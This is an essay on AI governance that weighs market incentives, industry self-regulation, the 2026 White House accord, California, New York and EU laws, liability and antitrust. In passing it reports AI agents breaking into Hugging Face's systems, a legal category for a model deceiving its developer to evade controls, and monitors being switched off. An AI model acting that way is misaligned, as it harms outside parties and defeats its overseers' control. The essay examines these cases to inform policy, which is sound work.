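Zuckerberg wrote on 15 September that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He also argued that companies face "significant" liability if their models cause harm (The Standard, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely*). As an example, he said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent to improve security without asking anyone else to wait. At a conference the same day, Huang said that safety is a problem for engineers, not lawyers. He said that a company that doubts its product should hold it back until it is confident, and that no new laws are needed (Infobae,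 2026, *No necesitamos nuevas leyes ni nuevas regulaciones*).

Competition gives AI companies a reason to prevent many harms to customers. A business whose AI agent deletes its records will cancel the contract and warn others. A chatbot that keeps inventing facts will lose users to one that doesn't. Engineers can fix many of these faults, and companies have a commercial reason to have them fixed quickly.

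The argument is weaker when the people who get hurt aren't the ones who pay. Advertisers, not children, pay for Instagram. Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle lawsuits by US states over children's safety, while admitting no wrongdoing. That was a large penalty, but it took the lawsuits to get it, and by then many of the children had grown up.

Outsiders have even less influence. OpenAI never intended to sell the research model that attacked Hugging Face, so Hugging Face couldn't punish OpenAI by cancelling a subscription to it. An employer may be satisfied with ranking software that unfairly rejects some applicants. Customers will pay for a model that does what they ask, but the public sometimes needs it to refuse. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's own example, because a fraudster also wants an obedient agent.

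Lawsuits can protect outsiders, but only if the victims can find out what happened and prove who caused it. Victims also can't recover more than the company has. If a model helped to start a pandemic, the damage could be many times greater than its developer's value, so the threat of a lawsuit would cover only a fraction of the risk. The market argument is therefore fairly good for faulty products but poor for catastrophes. Infobae points out that the argument also suits Nvidia commercially, because the company's growth depends on selling more AI systems.

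### Chemical companies and nuclear operators

Other industries have tried to control shared dangers themselves. The US chemical industry's trade association started the Responsible Care programme in 1989 in response to the industry's bad public image (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance.

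Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied pollution at about 1,500 chemical companies in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). After allowing for differences in plant size and products, they found that members of the industry's self-regulation program didn't improve faster than other companies. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), members improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole.

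Joining required little of a company, and the programme could not enforce its standards. A company could therefore join, share in the industry's better reputation and keep polluting as before. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

American nuclear operators did better. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of the institute, takes its title from the operators' belief that an accident at any one plant could close them all. Inspectors from the institute visit and grade each plant. The institute reports the grades to a private meeting of chief executives, who want to avoid ranking last in front of their peers.

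Peer pressure wasn't always enough. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and senior executives left. In Rees's account, operators listened to the institute largely because the regulator stood behind it.

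That threat of closure is probably the most important difference between the two schemes. The institute also had inspectors who understood the work, and every US operator of a nuclear power plant belonged to it. But most nuclear operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so unlike AI companies, they could help one another without losing customers. Rees's book is a history with no comparison group, so it can't show how much safer the institute made the plants.

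A regulator isn't enough either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that Japan's system before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while companies formally complied with the rules.

### The White House accord

Two weeks after Huang said that no new laws were needed, he and the leaders of five other companies signed a promise to police themselves. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, covers Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised to do four things, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

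- monitor its models during training and use, and stop them from getting into other people's systems
- set up an internal team to check that these controls work
- have an independent outsider check them too
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the results

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

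The companies are still setting it up. Members of the administration's AI task force met them on 3 December and announced dates for the next steps, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company should have formed its internal team and hired an auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for its controls, and it "will aim" to have held the first meeting of its board committee.

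The accord improves on the early Responsible Care programme because it requires outside auditors. But each company hires its own auditors, and Gan notes that the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results, set penalties, or limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, if audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, though the companies would also respond by racing faster. Adding a common speed limit to the same safety spending would cut the risk to about 4%.

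The government has some power over a company that breaks its word. It can take a model off the market, as the Commerce Department had shown in June when it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. But the accord doesn't specify which failures would lead to a suspension, so companies can't easily tell which broken promises would put a model at risk. The accord would be more like the nuclear scheme if an auditor's unresolved warning went straight to an official with a clear power to stop the work.

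### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most measures to manage AI risk were still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of them into law.

| Law | Main duties | Status in December 2026 | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
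| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model; for the most powerful, also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
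| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | Manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for hiring | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is lower for small firms |

Under California's law, the state's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that breaks its own safety framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But the company still writes the framework, and can weaken it as long as it publishes the change and the reasons within 30 days. So the law wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause even if competitors didn't.

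The fine is also small. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company of that size earns $1 million in less than a day, and a fast release could easily be worth more. A fine at the EU's 3% would cost the same company at least $15 million, and could cost a company with revenue of $50 billion $1.5 billion. California's law probably works more by exposing a company to embarrassment and later lawsuits than through its fines.

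Incident reporting has gaps too. In California, developers must report a critical incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but the reports are confidential. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI's agents met that definition when they broke into Hugging Face.

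In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down* (2026), Brad Carson, who runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, asks Congress to require companies to report incidents during internal testing and preserve the logs. He also wants auditors to have guaranteed access, because METR and Redwood Research could examine only what OpenAI let them see. These rules would fix some of the worst weaknesses in the Hugging Face investigation, and they wouldn't require anyone to agree on how likely extinction is.

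Whistleblower protection makes it easier to catch a company that skimps on safety. California's law forbids large developers to punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager, and requires those developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing serious risks, so Jacob Coxon, who trained models, might not have qualified. It also doesn't cover going to the press, as David Robinson did. New York's act has no whistleblower section, though the state's general labour law protects workers who report a substantial danger to public safety. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

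Both state laws could still face a federal challenge, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to contest state AI laws that conflict with his policy.

The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers must meet those duties whether or not they sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in some other way. The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations, as Kierans and colleagues explain. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, which partly addresses the problem of foreign rivals, but it may not cover a research model that its developer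 never puts on the market.

For most start-ups, the rules on high-risk uses matter more. If the five-person firm that ranks job applicants sells in the EU, its software is high-risk under the Act, whoever trained the model. An amendment postponed the firm's duties from August 2026 to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until the duties apply, the firm's founder can choose whether to keep records and test for unfairness.

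### Liability

Voluntary promises can gain legal force through negligence law. Kierans and colleagues argue that published standards can help an American judge decide what counts as reasonable care. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner lost because the boat had no working radio. Few tugs carried one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo that sank. By the same reasoning, OpenAI couldn't defend switching off its monitors just by showing that other companies do the same.

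This gives companies a reason to take precautions, but it might also discourage them from publishing ambitious promises that a lawyer could later quote against them. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by setting minimum safety standards for all companies, whatever they have promised.

Liability law for AI is still unsettled. The EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, but its revised product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, cover software. They make producers pay for injuries from defective products, even without proof of negligence. In the United States, the administration's task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The task force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of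 February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Even strict liability can't fully cover a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company. The United States dealt with this problem in nuclear power by requiring insurance and capping what operators owe. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI companies a similar cap in return for certified safety practices. The cap might persuade companies to accept inspection, but victims or taxpayers would bear any loss above it, so the certificate would have to be hard to get.

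### Competition law and joint slowdowns

A and B could solve the problem in the two-company game by agreeing to be careful. Such an agreement is risky under competition law, because companies that agree to release products later may also be protecting their profits at customers' expense.

In September, Dario Amodei asked for antitrust permission so that rivals could coordinate a slower pace. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson replied in effect that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, according to The Standard. The commission has since opened an investigation into several leading AI companies.

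Some agreements carry more antitrust risk than others. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which authorities weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting instead of condemning them outright. Companies can therefore probably develop a common test for dangerous hacking skills, but an agreement to hold back all new models for three months is much closer to a limit on output. Even the White House accord, which commits its signatories to meet regularly and set safety standards, may raise antitrust concerns, though it contains no terms about speed.

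Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since a cartel would also claim to be acting for the public good. But it is a reason for the government to supervise a slowdown rather than forbid one. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, as Amodei has proposed, the companies would be obeying a law and wouldn't need a private agreement. Even without such a law, competition law doesn't prevent any company from slowing down on its own.

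### Whether rules protect the large companies

Ferguson also warns that companies may use safety arguments to lobby for rules that form a "moat" against competitors. Compliance has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If a rule costs $1 million a year to follow, a company with revenue of $500 million spends 0.2% of it, while a start-up with revenue of $500,000 would need twice its revenue to comply.

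The objection that rules burden small firms has limited force against the laws on frontier models, because California's revenue threshold exempts nearly every start-up from the main duties. It is stronger against the EU's rules for high-risk uses, which apply to companies of every size. Lower fines for small firms help, and free testing tools and standard forms would too. But exempting small firms completely would be hard to justify, since being rejected by a small company's software harms an applicant as much as being rejected by a large company's.

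Companies have also lobbied against the kind of rules they praise. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI was asking EU officials to weaken the AI Act while Sam Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation. Greg Brockman, who signed the White House accord for OpenAI, has given millions of dollars with his wife to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes many state AI laws. The fund says it wants one national standard instead of 50 state ones. That is a legitimate aim, but until a national standard exists, a company that opposes state laws is in practice asking for no law.

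Anthropic's record is better but mixed. It helped weaken SB 1047 in 2024, then endorsed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 mostly required things Anthropic already did, so supporting it required little change from the company and put more pressure on its rivals. Amodei's proposed waiting period is stronger evidence that he wants real regulation, because it would slow Anthropic down too.

A founder in company A's position has a selfish reason to want the penalty. If B would race without it, A gets at most 2 without the penalty and 3 with it. There is nothing wrong with that motive, but it makes general support for regulation weak evidence of a founder's motives. Founders who want the public to believe them could publish their lobbyists' requests and every political donation, and name a specific bill they would support even though it would slow their own company.
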